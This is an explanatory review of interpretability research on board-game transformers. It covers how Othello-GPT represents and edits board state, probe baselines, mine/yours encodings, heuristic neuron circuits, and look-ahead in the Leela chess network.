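# World models, rule heuristics and look-ahead in board-game transformers

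## Othello, chess and the tools for looking inside a network

Board-game transformers are neural networks that output moves in games such as Othello and chess, and they share their basic design with today's language models. Researchers study them to learn how they compute their moves. When such a network follows the rules or plays well, it may be using a compact procedure like one a programmer would write, a very large number of learned patterns that are each useful in a few situations, or some of both.

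Games are convenient for studying how networks reason, since anyone can check the rules and, in many positions, the best move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, add that chess is also useful because people already know how to write chess programs by hand, so they know what reasoning to look for in a network. Human players and hand-written programs work out future moves before choosing the present one. A network might choose moves without doing this. For example, it could learn to play knight forks (attacks by one knight on two pieces at once) purely from their geometry, because they are usually good moves.

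Observers can rarely tell from a network's moves alone whether it is following a procedure or relying on a collection of patterns, because a big enough collection can give the same output as a procedure in nearly every position. In 2021 Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on written records of chess games, and its predictions suggested that it was tracking the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent World Representations* that this work did not examine what form any internal record of the board took. Researchers investigate such questions through mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

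### The two games

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board, played with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. In the notation of the Othello-GPT papers, letters name the rows from the top and numbers name the columns, so C4 lies below B4. The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black moves first. Each move places a disc on an empty square and must flank the opponent, which means trapping one or more opposing discs in a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another of the same colour. All the trapped discs then flip. The game ends when neither player has a legal move, and the player with more discs wins.

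Black has four possible first moves: C5, D6, E3 and F4. If Black plays C5, the white disc directly below, on D5, is trapped between C5 and the black disc on E5, so it flips to black. White now has only the disc on E4 and three possible moves: C4 (which flips D4), C6 (which flips D5, along the diagonal) and E6 (which flips E5). If White chooses C6, D5 turns white again, having changed colour twice in two moves without either player placing a disc on it.

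The same position illustrates the two kinds of computation. A compact procedure for finding legal moves would check all eight directions from each empty square and count the square as legal if, in any direction, one or more opposing discs are followed immediately by a friendly one. A rule heuristic is much narrower. For example, if C6 is empty, D5 is black and E4 is white, then C6 is legal for White. This rule is always correct, but it covers only one square, one diagonal and one length of run. A looser rule that left out E4 would be right only some of the time.

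In chess, a player gives check by attacking the enemy king, and the opponent must deal with the threat at once. If no legal move removes the threat, the position is checkmate and the game is over. A sacrifice gives up a piece in return for something worth more. A position's principal variation is the best line of play for both sides from that point. In studies of the chess network Leela, a "move" is one action by one player, which chess players would call a ply or half-move.

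An example from Jenner and colleagues shows all of this in three moves. Chess notation gives the column before the row, the reverse of the Othello papers, so g6 is column g, row 6. White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. On its next turn, the third move of this principal variation, White moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. The first move immediately loses a knight and is good only because of the rook move that follows.

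### How a transformer works

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, the units that make up its input. In a language model these are words or parts of words, and in the game networks they are moves or squares. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and normally adds information about the token's position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest following one such vector on its way through the network. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

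$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the layer's attention output has joined it. Since every component adds to the stream, its value at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier components wrote. Researchers can therefore split an output into contributions from individual parts.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several parallel attention heads. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of the receiving position's query with the key at each position it can draw on, divides by a constant, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to mix the values and adds the mixture to the receiving position's stream. Each weight therefore determines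 how much passes from one move or square to another.

The second part of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function that suppresses low values, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the stream's original size. The numbers that come out of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons. A neuron switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough, and then adds a fixed direction to the stream. This resembles an if-then rule, so neurons are an obvious place to look for rule heuristics.

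After the last layer, an output head turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each possible answer. The softmax formula then converts the logits into probabilities.

### A list of moves and a picture of the board

Othello-GPT receives a game as a sequence of moves, which it processes like the words of a sentence. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which players can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). A causal mask restricts each move's attention to itself and earlier moves. The input doesn't include the colour of any disc or the layout of the board, and the network starts with no information about which squares are neighbours, such as C4 and B4. After the two moves of the worked example, its entire input is "C5, C6", and it must derive anything it computes about the owner of D5 from that list.

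The network predicts the next legal move. In the version researchers study most, it is trained on games of random legal moves, so when K moves are legal, the ideal output gives each a probability of 1/K. This training does not reward good play. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, contrast this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which was trained to win.

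Leela Chess Zero is an engine of the AlphaZero type. Normally, an external program, Monte Carlo tree search, calls the network repeatedly as it explores lines of play. Jenner and colleagues studied a single pass through the network without this search. Leela receives the board itself, with one token for each of the 64 squares, and its attention runs in both directions between any two squares. The logit for a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, so those squares are a natural place to start looking for a move in the network.

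| | Othello-GPT | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The moves so far | The current board |
| One token | A move | A square |
| Attention | Current and earlier moves only | Between all squares |
| Output | A score for each of 60 squares | A score for each possible chess move |
| Size | 8 layers of 8 heads, 25 million parameters | 15 layers of 24 heads, 109 million parameters |

### Reading a network with probes

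A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network unchanged. To read one Othello square, the probe multiplies the residual stream by a learned matrix and converts the result into probabilities that the square is empty, black or white. High accuracy on positions the probe wasn't trained on indicates that the activations contain the square's state in a form that weighted sums can extract.

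Whether a probe's accuracy counts as high depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a randomly initialised Othello-GPT. These probes misclassified 27 to 29 per cent of squares, against 47 per cent for a constant guess of "empty", so even an untrained network preserves a fair amount of information about the board. Barez and colleagues also recommend a control task, which involves training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

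A probe can also pick up the wrong property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may rely on the identity of the word. Occupancy poses a similar problem in Othello. A square outside the centre is occupied exactly when its name appears in the move list, so decoding occupancy from the network reveals little. Colour is a harder target because it depends on the whole sequence of flips.

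Nonlinear probes, which have hidden layers of their own, find more than linear probes do, but they may compute some of those features themselves. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes a common view that linear probes reveal features the network uses, while complex probes risk inferring features it doesn't use, and cautions that not all such assumptions are equally well founded. The caution is fair, since a linear probe doesn't show that the network uses a feature either.

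A network's internal state can contain information that its output doesn't use, as a small example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows. Suppose a label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a network's final internal state is Z. The network scores its first option 0 and its second option Z − 2. The second score is either −2 or −1, so the network always picks the first option and is right half the time. A probe on the internal state would be right every time. Something similar happens in practice. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes have recovered correct answers from trained models in cases where the model's output was a fabrication.

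### Testing what a network uses

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene. Activation patching compares two inputs, a clean position and a corrupted one that differs in some small respect, such as an extra or missing piece. The researchers run the network on both, and then run the clean position again with one activation overwritten by its value from the corrupted run. If M is a measure of performance, the effect of the patch is

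$$s = M(\text{clean run}) - M(\text{clean run with the activation replaced}).$$

For Leela, M is the log odds of the best move, ln(p/(1 − p)). A fall of 1.5 in M lowers a probability of 50 per cent to about 18 per cent.

A large patching effect shows that the output depended on some information in the activation that differed between the two boards, but not what that information was. The choice of corrupted board also matters. Jenner and colleagues explain that a very different board changes activations throughout the network, and patching then reveals nothing specific about look-ahead. Researchers can make the test more precise by patching only the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction. If the output shifts accordingly, they have evidence that the network uses the information the probe detects.

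Ablation, a cruder method, sets a component's activity to zero or to its average. A loss of performance indicates that the network needed the component on those inputs, but a control makes the result much more informative. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) includes one. The researchers selected neurons that appeared to respond to one three-square pattern that makes a move legal, and set them to zero both in positions where that pattern made the move legal and in positions where a different pattern did. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move lost more than nine-tenths of its probability in 34 per cent of cases with the targeted pattern, and in 8 per cent of cases with the control pattern. So the neurons play some part in how the network handles their pattern. But in about two-thirds of the targeted cases the move kept at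 least a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their analysis is missing other mechanisms.

An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because another component may do the same job. This is one reason Barez and colleagues separate necessity from sufficiency. A set of components is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers overwrite everything else. Few of the sets identified so far are small, necessary and sufficient at once. By the survey's estimate, the identified sets typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

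The logit lens feeds the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly to the network's output head, skipping the remaining layers. Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction changes with depth. Beckmann and Queloz report that in language models the predictions mostly become more refined from layer to layer without changing radically. Middle layers may hold information in a form that the output head cannot read, so the lens can miss it. Like a probe, the lens only decodes information, so a prediction that appears at layer 6 may play no part in what layers 7 and 8 compute.

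Sparse autoencoders address the problem that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. This apparently happens because networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, which is called superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each direction. Since the method needs no labels, it can find features that nobody thought to probe for. Researchers dispute whether these features are the network's own units. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start, and they advise treating any one dictionary as a valid approximation rather than the true set.

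### State, computation and future

Debates about what game networks have learned often conflate three questions: whether the network represents the current state of the game, how it computes that state and its output, and whether it looks ahead to future states. Evidence that answers one question may not answer the others.

Probes and interventions together can establish that a network represents the board state. Li and colleagues claimed this for Othello-GPT when they decoded the board from the network's activations and edited it. The result is substantial because Othello-GPT's input contains no board. Leela takes the board as input, so there is little question that it represents the current position.

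A probe that reads D5 correctly does not show how the network computed the state of that square. The result would look the same whether the network replayed the game in order or added up the contributions of hundreds of narrow rules. The hypothesis that Othello-GPT relies on a bag of heuristics is about how it computes the board, so it does not conflict with the claim that the network has a world model. A network could also combine the two methods, and Beckmann and Queloz argue that in language models sophisticated mechanisms and simple heuristics exist side by side.

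When Othello-GPT trains on random games, future states matter little, because the legality of a move depends only on the current board. They matter more in chess, as the knight sacrifice on g6 shows. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela uses look-ahead, meaning that it represents moves it has not yet played and depends on them to choose its next move. Search would also require the network to generate several lines of play, evaluate them and compare the results. A network could represent one promising continuation, perhaps suggested by a familiar pattern of pieces, without searching.

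## How the board is read from Othello-GPT and edited

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and tested it on games it had not seen. The move it rated most probable at each step was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To test whether the network had memorised games, they trained another copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. This copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent. It can't have done this by recalling sequences of moves, although it may have met some of the test positions in training, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

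### Reading the board

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified 20.4 to 23.1 per cent of squares, depending on the layer, only slightly better than their error rate of 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network.

Probes with one hidden layer did much better. Their error was 11.3 per cent after layer 1, 3.4 per cent after layer 4 and 1.7 per cent after layer 7, before rising to 4.6 per cent after layer 8, whose output goes straight to the move prediction. On the untrained network, these probes still got about 26 per cent of squares wrong, so their extra capacity alone does not explain their accuracy. The probes were most accurate for squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not for too long. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network takes time to register a change and later loses some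 of that information. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board and that the representation is essentially nonlinear, though later work overturned the second conclusion.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed what the probe detected and watched the predicted moves. They held the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation $x$ until the probe reported a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square:

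$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

In this formula $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step.

The position after C5 and C6 in the worked example illustrates the test. Black has discs on C5, D4 and E5, and White has discs on C6, D5 and E4. It is Black's turn, and the legal moves are C7, D6, E3 and F4. Suppose an edit turns D5 from white to black. D6 becomes illegal, because it depended on trapping D5 against D4. B7 and F3 become legal, because B7 would trap C6 against D5, and F3 would trap E4 against D5. If the network uses the board that the probe detects, it should stop predicting D6 and start predicting B7 and F3.

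Editing one layer is rarely enough, because later layers also draw on the activations of earlier moves, which still carry information about the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues changed C4 at layer 5, but by layer 6 the probe's output had returned to the original colour. They therefore edited the latest move's activation at every layer from a chosen one to the last. Starting at layer 4 worked best, because earlier layers do not yet represent the board reliably, and edits confined to the final layers leave the network too little computation to change its predicted moves.

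The researchers ran 1,000 tests on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on boards that it cannot. The edited D5 board is one of the unreachable boards, since White's first move always leaves White with at least three discs. For an edited board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the network's top N predictions and counted both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as errors. Without editing, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. With editing, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06.

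Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so any test with a mistake scores at least 2. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94 per cent of the edits produced exactly the right list. The results on unreachable boards are the stronger evidence, because those boards could not have appeared in training, so the network could not have stored their legal moves.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares matter for a given prediction. They changed the represented state of each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. When a move was legal along two lines, the network still predicted it after one line was edited, which is correct because the other line kept it legal.

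### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Accuracy rose from 90.9 per cent at the earliest layer they probed to 99.6 per cent at the best one. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white did not exceed 75 per cent at any layer.

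A little algebra explains the gap. Let $s$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. For an occupied square, let $m$ be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $c$ be +1 if it is black and −1 if it is white. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn, so

$$c = m \times s.$$

Suppose the network stores $m$ and $s$ along separate directions and does not store $c$. A linear probe for colour must then find a weighted sum, $am + bs + d$, that is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, $m = s = 1$ and $m = s = -1$, add up to $2d$, so $d$ must be positive. The scores for the two white cases, $m = 1, s = -1$ and $m = -1, s = 1$, also add up to $2d$, so $d$ must be negative. Since $d$ cannot be both, no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly.

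A hidden layer removes the problem. The usual nonlinear function in these probes, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and two such units are enough to recover the colour of a square:

$$c = \text{ReLU}(m + s) + \text{ReLU}(-m - s) - 1.$$

This also explains the size of the linear probes' errors. About 53 per cent of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the remaining 47 per cent, or 23.5 per cent of all squares. The linear probes' error rates on the trained network were only slightly lower, at 20.4 to 23.1 per cent.

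Two squares from the worked example show how the relative labels behave:

| Position | To move | D5 | D5, relative | D4 | D4, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | White | Yours | Black | Mine |
| After C5 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |
| After C6 | Black | White | Yours | Black | Mine |

D5 changes colour on both turns, yet its relative label stays the same. The player who flips a disc owns it when the turn passes, so a newly flipped disc is always "yours" to the next player. D4 never changes colour, so its relative label alternates. Relative labels suit the task, though they look awkward to a person watching the board. The rules are identical for both players, so a network that uses relative labels can apply one set of rules on every turn. With black and white labels, it would need two.

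The attention heads provide further evidence that the network itself uses the relative scheme. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. These heads switch between odd- and even-numbered moves at each step.

Li and colleagues' measurements were sound, but they labelled pieces as black or white, which were the wrong labels for this network and made a linear representation look nonlinear. A probe may fail only because the researcher tested for the wrong property.

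### Editing with a single vector

If the model represents the board linearly, editing it should not require repeated gradient steps. Nanda and colleagues multiplied the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" by a constant and added it to the residual stream at each layer. They tested this on 1,000 positions. They also tried removing discs from the board, which Li and colleagues had not done. The table gives the average number of errors, counted as before.

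| Edit | No editing | Gradient method | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simple method did at least as well in both tests. It also worked late in the game. On positions after move 30, edits reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

Linear directions also let researchers trace which components wrote information into the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues did this for empty squares. They multiplied each move's vector by the weight matrices of each attention head in the first layer to get the vector that the head writes when it copies that move to later positions. For the best-matching head for each square, this vector pointed almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). The heads evidently copy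 information about which squares have been filled to later positions, and the absence of that information marks a square as empty. A probe that distinguishes empty from occupied squares was 76.8 per cent accurate before the first layer's attention and 98.9 per cent accurate immediately after it.

So the network settles occupancy almost at once, by looking up the move list. Ownership takes several more layers.

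### How much of the board comes free

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises a common concern about nonlinear probes in discussing the original result, that the probe rather than the network may have computed the board. The algebra above shows that this was partly true. Li and colleagues' probes had to combine ownership with whose turn it was, which the network itself may never do. But two hidden units per square are enough for that step, and a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" doesn't need it.

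A subtler worry is that much of the board may be predictable without working out any flips, because most squares are empty early in the game and many discs still belong to whoever placed them. Comparisons with an untrained network do not settle how much this contributes to probe accuracy. Li and colleagues' linear probes beat a constant guess on such a network, but those of Nanda and colleagues were right on only 34 to 37 per cent of squares, well below the 62 per cent they got by choosing each square's most common state.

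Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured the contribution directly. He trained classifiers on simple summaries of the move list, without any access to the network, and treated their accuracy as a floor. The ceiling is 100 per cent, because the moves fully determine the board. If the floor is $F$ and a probe's accuracy is $A$, the probe recovers this share of the room above the floor:

$$U = \frac{A - F}{1 - F}.$$

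The richest summary records whether a player has placed a disc on each square, which player it was and how long ago. It amounts to the board as it would be if no disc had ever flipped. After C5 in the worked example, that board still has a white disc on D5, where the real one has a black disc. Garg tested the released network on 1,000 random games, in which it predicted a legal move in 99.94 per cent of positions. (The figure was 98.67 per cent just after a player had passed, which the move list does not record.)

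| Information behind the floor | Floor, mine/yours | Share recovered, mine/yours | Share recovered, black/white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 96% | 33% |
| Also the last few moves | 0.66 | 96% | 24% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.81 | 92% | −30% |

Both shares are for linear probes. The probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent accuracy and recovered 92 per cent of the room above the no-flip floor. The black-and-white probe, at 74 per cent, did worse than a classifier that had never seen the network. Garg also trained probes on the network's activations and the no-flip summary together. For "mine" and "yours", the activations added 18 percentage points to what the summary gave on its own. For black and white they added nothing. Even the nonlinear black-and-white probe, which looks impressive at 89 per cent, recovered only 45 per cent of the room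 above the no-flip floor. (Garg trained his probes on fewer positions than the original studies did, so these shares are probably too low.)

This is a good answer to the worry about easy predictions. The network's activations contain the results of flips, which weighted sums can extract. The test is much weaker evidence of how the network obtains those results. Garg's baseline ignores flips, and he points out that one which approximated them with heuristics would score higher and reduce the 92 per cent. A network that estimated flips with many decent rules of thumb could do very well on this measure.

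### Other networks and the shape of the board

Othello-GPT is a single small network, and larger or different ones may not learn the same thing. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, every model's top move was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With only 2 million games, error rates were between 7.6 and 16.6 per cent. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent, even with the full set of games.

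Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, partly because a probe reveals little about how information is arranged overall, so they compared models with one another. They took two models' final-layer activations for the same partial games, found the linear map that best aligned one set with the other, and measured how similar the results were. They also learned such maps without labelling which activations belonged together, which is harder, and report accuracy of up to 99 per cent. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provide.

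Similarity at the final layer seems to be weak evidence that the seven models represent a board, because they all learned to predict the same legal moves and the final layer is where a network prepares its prediction. Two networks that agreed on the legal moves would look alike there even if neither had represented a board. The similarity does show that different models reach similar final representations, but editing remains the better test of whether a network uses a board.

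Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure within Othello-GPT itself. An ordinary set of linear probes treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Nothing in it reflects the fact that "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" have something in common. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, and converts the network's activation into a matrix $B$ that links the two. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

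$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe was 99 per cent accurate and used about 58 per cent as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method cut their accuracy to 85 per cent, so the probe's accuracy at this size depends on separating squares from states. One of the two numbers for each state separates empty from occupied, and the other separates mine from yours.

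The square vectors also resemble a map of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60 per cent of these were its neighbours on the board, though nothing in the input marks squares as adjacent. Some of this pattern could come from the statistics of Othello positions or from the design of the probe, so they trained the same probe on artificial activations that encoded real boards with random vectors. Distances in rows and columns explained 54 per cent of the variation in similarity between squares for Othello-GPT and 24 per cent for the artificial activations. This means that the position statistics and the probe produce part of the map, but a good deal of it comes from the network.

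Edits made through this probe brought errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. The researchers tried ten strengths for each edit on every test position, which makes low error rates easier to achieve than using a single fixed strength. They claim only that Othello-GPT's linear directions can be divided into square and colour parts, not that the model keeps separate representations of squares and colours.

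### When the rules change

Changing the rules of the game can show which findings depend on the details of Othello. *MetaOthello* (2026) trains transformers on mixtures of games. In NoMidFlip, the variant closest to the original, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In DelFlank, which differs more, players may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and trapped discs disappear. A square can therefore be empty after a player has used it, so the move list no longer shows which squares are occupied. A third variant, Iago, keeps the rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

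Edits to the board in one game worked nearly as well with a probe from another game as with the first game's own probe. This suggests that a network trained on several games uses much the same board representation for all of them, even where the rules for updating it differ.

*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) compares several ways of editing, including an "inverse map" that predicts the activations that go with a desired board. Under the standard rules, every method worked on both reachable and unreachable boards, replicating the original finding. In a simpler game where players only had to place discs next to existing ones, steering with probes failed and only the inverse map succeeded. In another simplified game, where discs never flipped, a single probe could read the board at every step, but using it to steer the network failed. The inverse map could change single squares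 in that game only if the researchers fitted it separately to one time step.

So a probe that can read the board can't always be used to edit it. A likely reason is that without flips, the board is little more than the list of moves sorted by player. The network can look up those moves whenever it needs them, so assembling a board in one place is less useful. Standard Othello may be an unusually favourable case because its rules make it hard to work out a square's state from the moves.

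The same study also suggests that an edit can produce the right output without changing a world model. In Rayworld, another test environment, the network predicts the next frame of a scene with continuously varying positions. Probes found no direction that could steer those positions, yet the inverse map worked in every version, even though it accounted for only 32 to 58 per cent of the variation in the network's activations. The researchers suspect that the network has no internal model of positions, and that the map instead writes the network's own rendering of the next frame. This explanation is less plausible for Othello-GPT, because edits along simple probe directions also work there, and those directions describe squares rather than moves.

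### From a board to a way of computing it

The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it to choose moves is stronger than for most claims about the inside of a neural network. How it builds that representation is less clear. It has only eight layers, too few to replay the game in order, because a game can last 60 moves and each update depends on the one before. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as the game has moves.

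They did find one part of such a replay. A linear probe can detect which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 97 per cent at the best layer. The network also uses this information. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just flipped, the predictions moved towards those for a board on which that disc had not flipped. After C6, for example, that would be a board with D5 still black. Average errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but a weaker one than editing ownership directly.

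A program that replayed the game would need this list of flipped discs at every turn. Othello-GPT has the list without replaying the game, and may derive it from many local rules about which squares the players have filled and in what order.

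## How Othello-GPT works out who owns each square

In July 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager published *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on how the network works out the state of the board from a list of moves. They proposed that it uses many independent rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is often fallible. They could not rule out that the network also runs a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only the rules. This would explain why Othello-GPT very occasionally ranks an illegal move first, a mistake that a simple Othello program would never make.

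### Which squares are occupied

Working out whether a square is occupied is easier than working out who owns it, because the network only has to look up which squares are in the move list. Lin and colleagues traced this lookup through 50 test games in a working note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, and found one mechanism for the latest move and another for earlier moves.

In one of these games, a player fills B3 on move 30. The network's embedding of that move, the vector it starts from, already identifies the square. The embedding activates L0N1442 (neuron 1442 in layer 0, the first of eight), which pushes the residual stream away from the probe's direction for "B3 is empty". The neuron fires only on the move that fills B3. Each of the 60 playable squares appears to have one such "move-detector" neuron.

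On move 31 the latest token is a different square, so the information about B3 has to come from the previous position. Attention head 0.2 (head 2 of layer 0) attends mainly to the position one move back and copies information from it. Head 0.3 does the same for the position two moves back. Other heads in layer 0 attend to all of one player's earlier moves and could carry the older information, but Lin and colleagues offered this only as a conjecture.

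The move detectors are slightly puzzling, since the embedding could point away from "empty" without a neuron. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network may store the information twice because it has spare capacity. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes similar redundancy in a smaller network, a 6-million-parameter model trained on a 6×6 board. In that model, a head in layer 2 computes whether one particular square is empty, although layer 0 has apparently already done so.

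### One rule about ownership

To study how the model computes ownership, Lin and colleagues looked for a square whose probe reading changed between two layers, then traced what caused the change. Their case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, begins early in a game, just after a player has placed a disc on A4. After layer 0, the probe gives roughly equal odds that C4 is "mine" or "yours". After layer 1, it correctly gives "yours", meaning C4 belongs to the player who has just moved.

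Most of the change comes from the MLP in layer 1, where neuron L1N421 makes the largest single contribution. When this neuron fires, it pushes the readings of B4, C4 and D4, the three squares directly below A4, towards "yours". Its input comes largely from the embedding of A4 and from A4's move detector. The neuron seems to apply a crude rule that if a player has just filled A4, the squares below it now belong to that player.

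That guess would often be wrong, because A4 is on the top edge and a disc there can trap others along the row or either diagonal without trapping any in the column. The 50 test games show what the neuron does in such cases.

| After a player fills A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| B4 and C4 both belong to that player | 37 | Fires, correctly |
| B4 or C4 is empty | 6 | Stays silent |
| B4 or C4 belongs to the other player | 7 | Fires, wrongly |

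So the rule also requires B4 and C4 to be occupied. If they are, and a player has just filled A4, the rule assigns B4, C4 and D4 to that player. It probably has no condition on D4 because that is a centre square and is always occupied. Without the conditions on B4 and C4, the rule would have been right about B4, C4 and D4 in 37 of 50 games, or 74 per cent. With them, it was right in 37 of the 44 games in which it applied, or 84 per cent. To be more accurate, the neuron would need to use information about who owned the discs before the move.

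*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes the finding as a circuit for the flanking rule, in which a neuron fires after a flanking move and flips the opponent's discs. The neuron is less exact than this description suggests. In the seven games where it misfired, the move at A4 had flanked no discs in that column.

A second neuron, L0N377, implements the condition on B4 by suppressing L1N421. When a player fills A4, three heads in layer 0 (0.1, 0.4 and 0.5) bring in information from earlier moves. If B4 is among those moves, the heads send L0N377 a strong negative signal that keeps it from firing, so L1N421 can fire. If B4 has not been played, L0N377 fires and L1N421 does not. Across the 50 games, L0N377 fired in exactly the five where A4 came before B4. In the sixth game where L1N421 did not fire, the empty square was C4, and Lin and colleagues did not trace how the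 network handles that condition.

In the game where the case study began, L1N421 supplied about 37 per cent of the change in the reading of C4. About 60 per cent of the neuron's activation came from the signal that a player had just filled A4, so that signal, acting through L1N421, accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of the change. Two other neurons supplied another 30 per cent of the MLP's contribution. Like L1N421, they activate rarely and push several squares below A4 towards "yours".

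Later layers corrected the mistakes. In six of the seven misfires, the probe did not give the right owner with more than 80 per cent confidence until layer 3 or 4. In one game the probe had C4 right after layer 1, even though L1N421 had just pushed it toward the wrong owner. In two others, the probe already had a square wrong after layer 0, before L1N421 had any effect. The neuron is evidently one of several influences, and sometimes a minor one.

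Lin and colleagues also report that the rule does not hold when they shift it to other parts of the board. L1N421 covers one square and one direction, so the network must use other components elsewhere on the board.

### Adding up fallible rules

On the hypothesis that Othello-GPT computes the board with a bag of heuristics, the reading for each square is a running total. If $S_\ell$ is the score for "this square is yours" after layer $\ell$, then roughly

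$$S_\ell = S_{\text{start}} + \sum_{r} w_r f_r,$$

where the sum covers every rule in the layers so far, $f_r$ is how strongly rule $r$ fires, and $w_r$ is how far it pushes this square towards "yours" (or away, if negative).

A total of this kind can be much more accurate than its parts. If nine rules bear on a square, each is right 84 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 99 per cent of the time. The errors of real rules will not be independent, and the three neurons that respond to A4 probably make many of the same mistakes. But the model can still track the board almost perfectly using less accurate rules, as long as different rules fail in different positions.

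If the hypothesis is right, readings should also change direction as contributions arrive. Lin and colleagues applied a linear probe to every layer in many positions and found that the readings for individual squares often rise and fall between layers 0 and 4, then mostly settle around layer 5.

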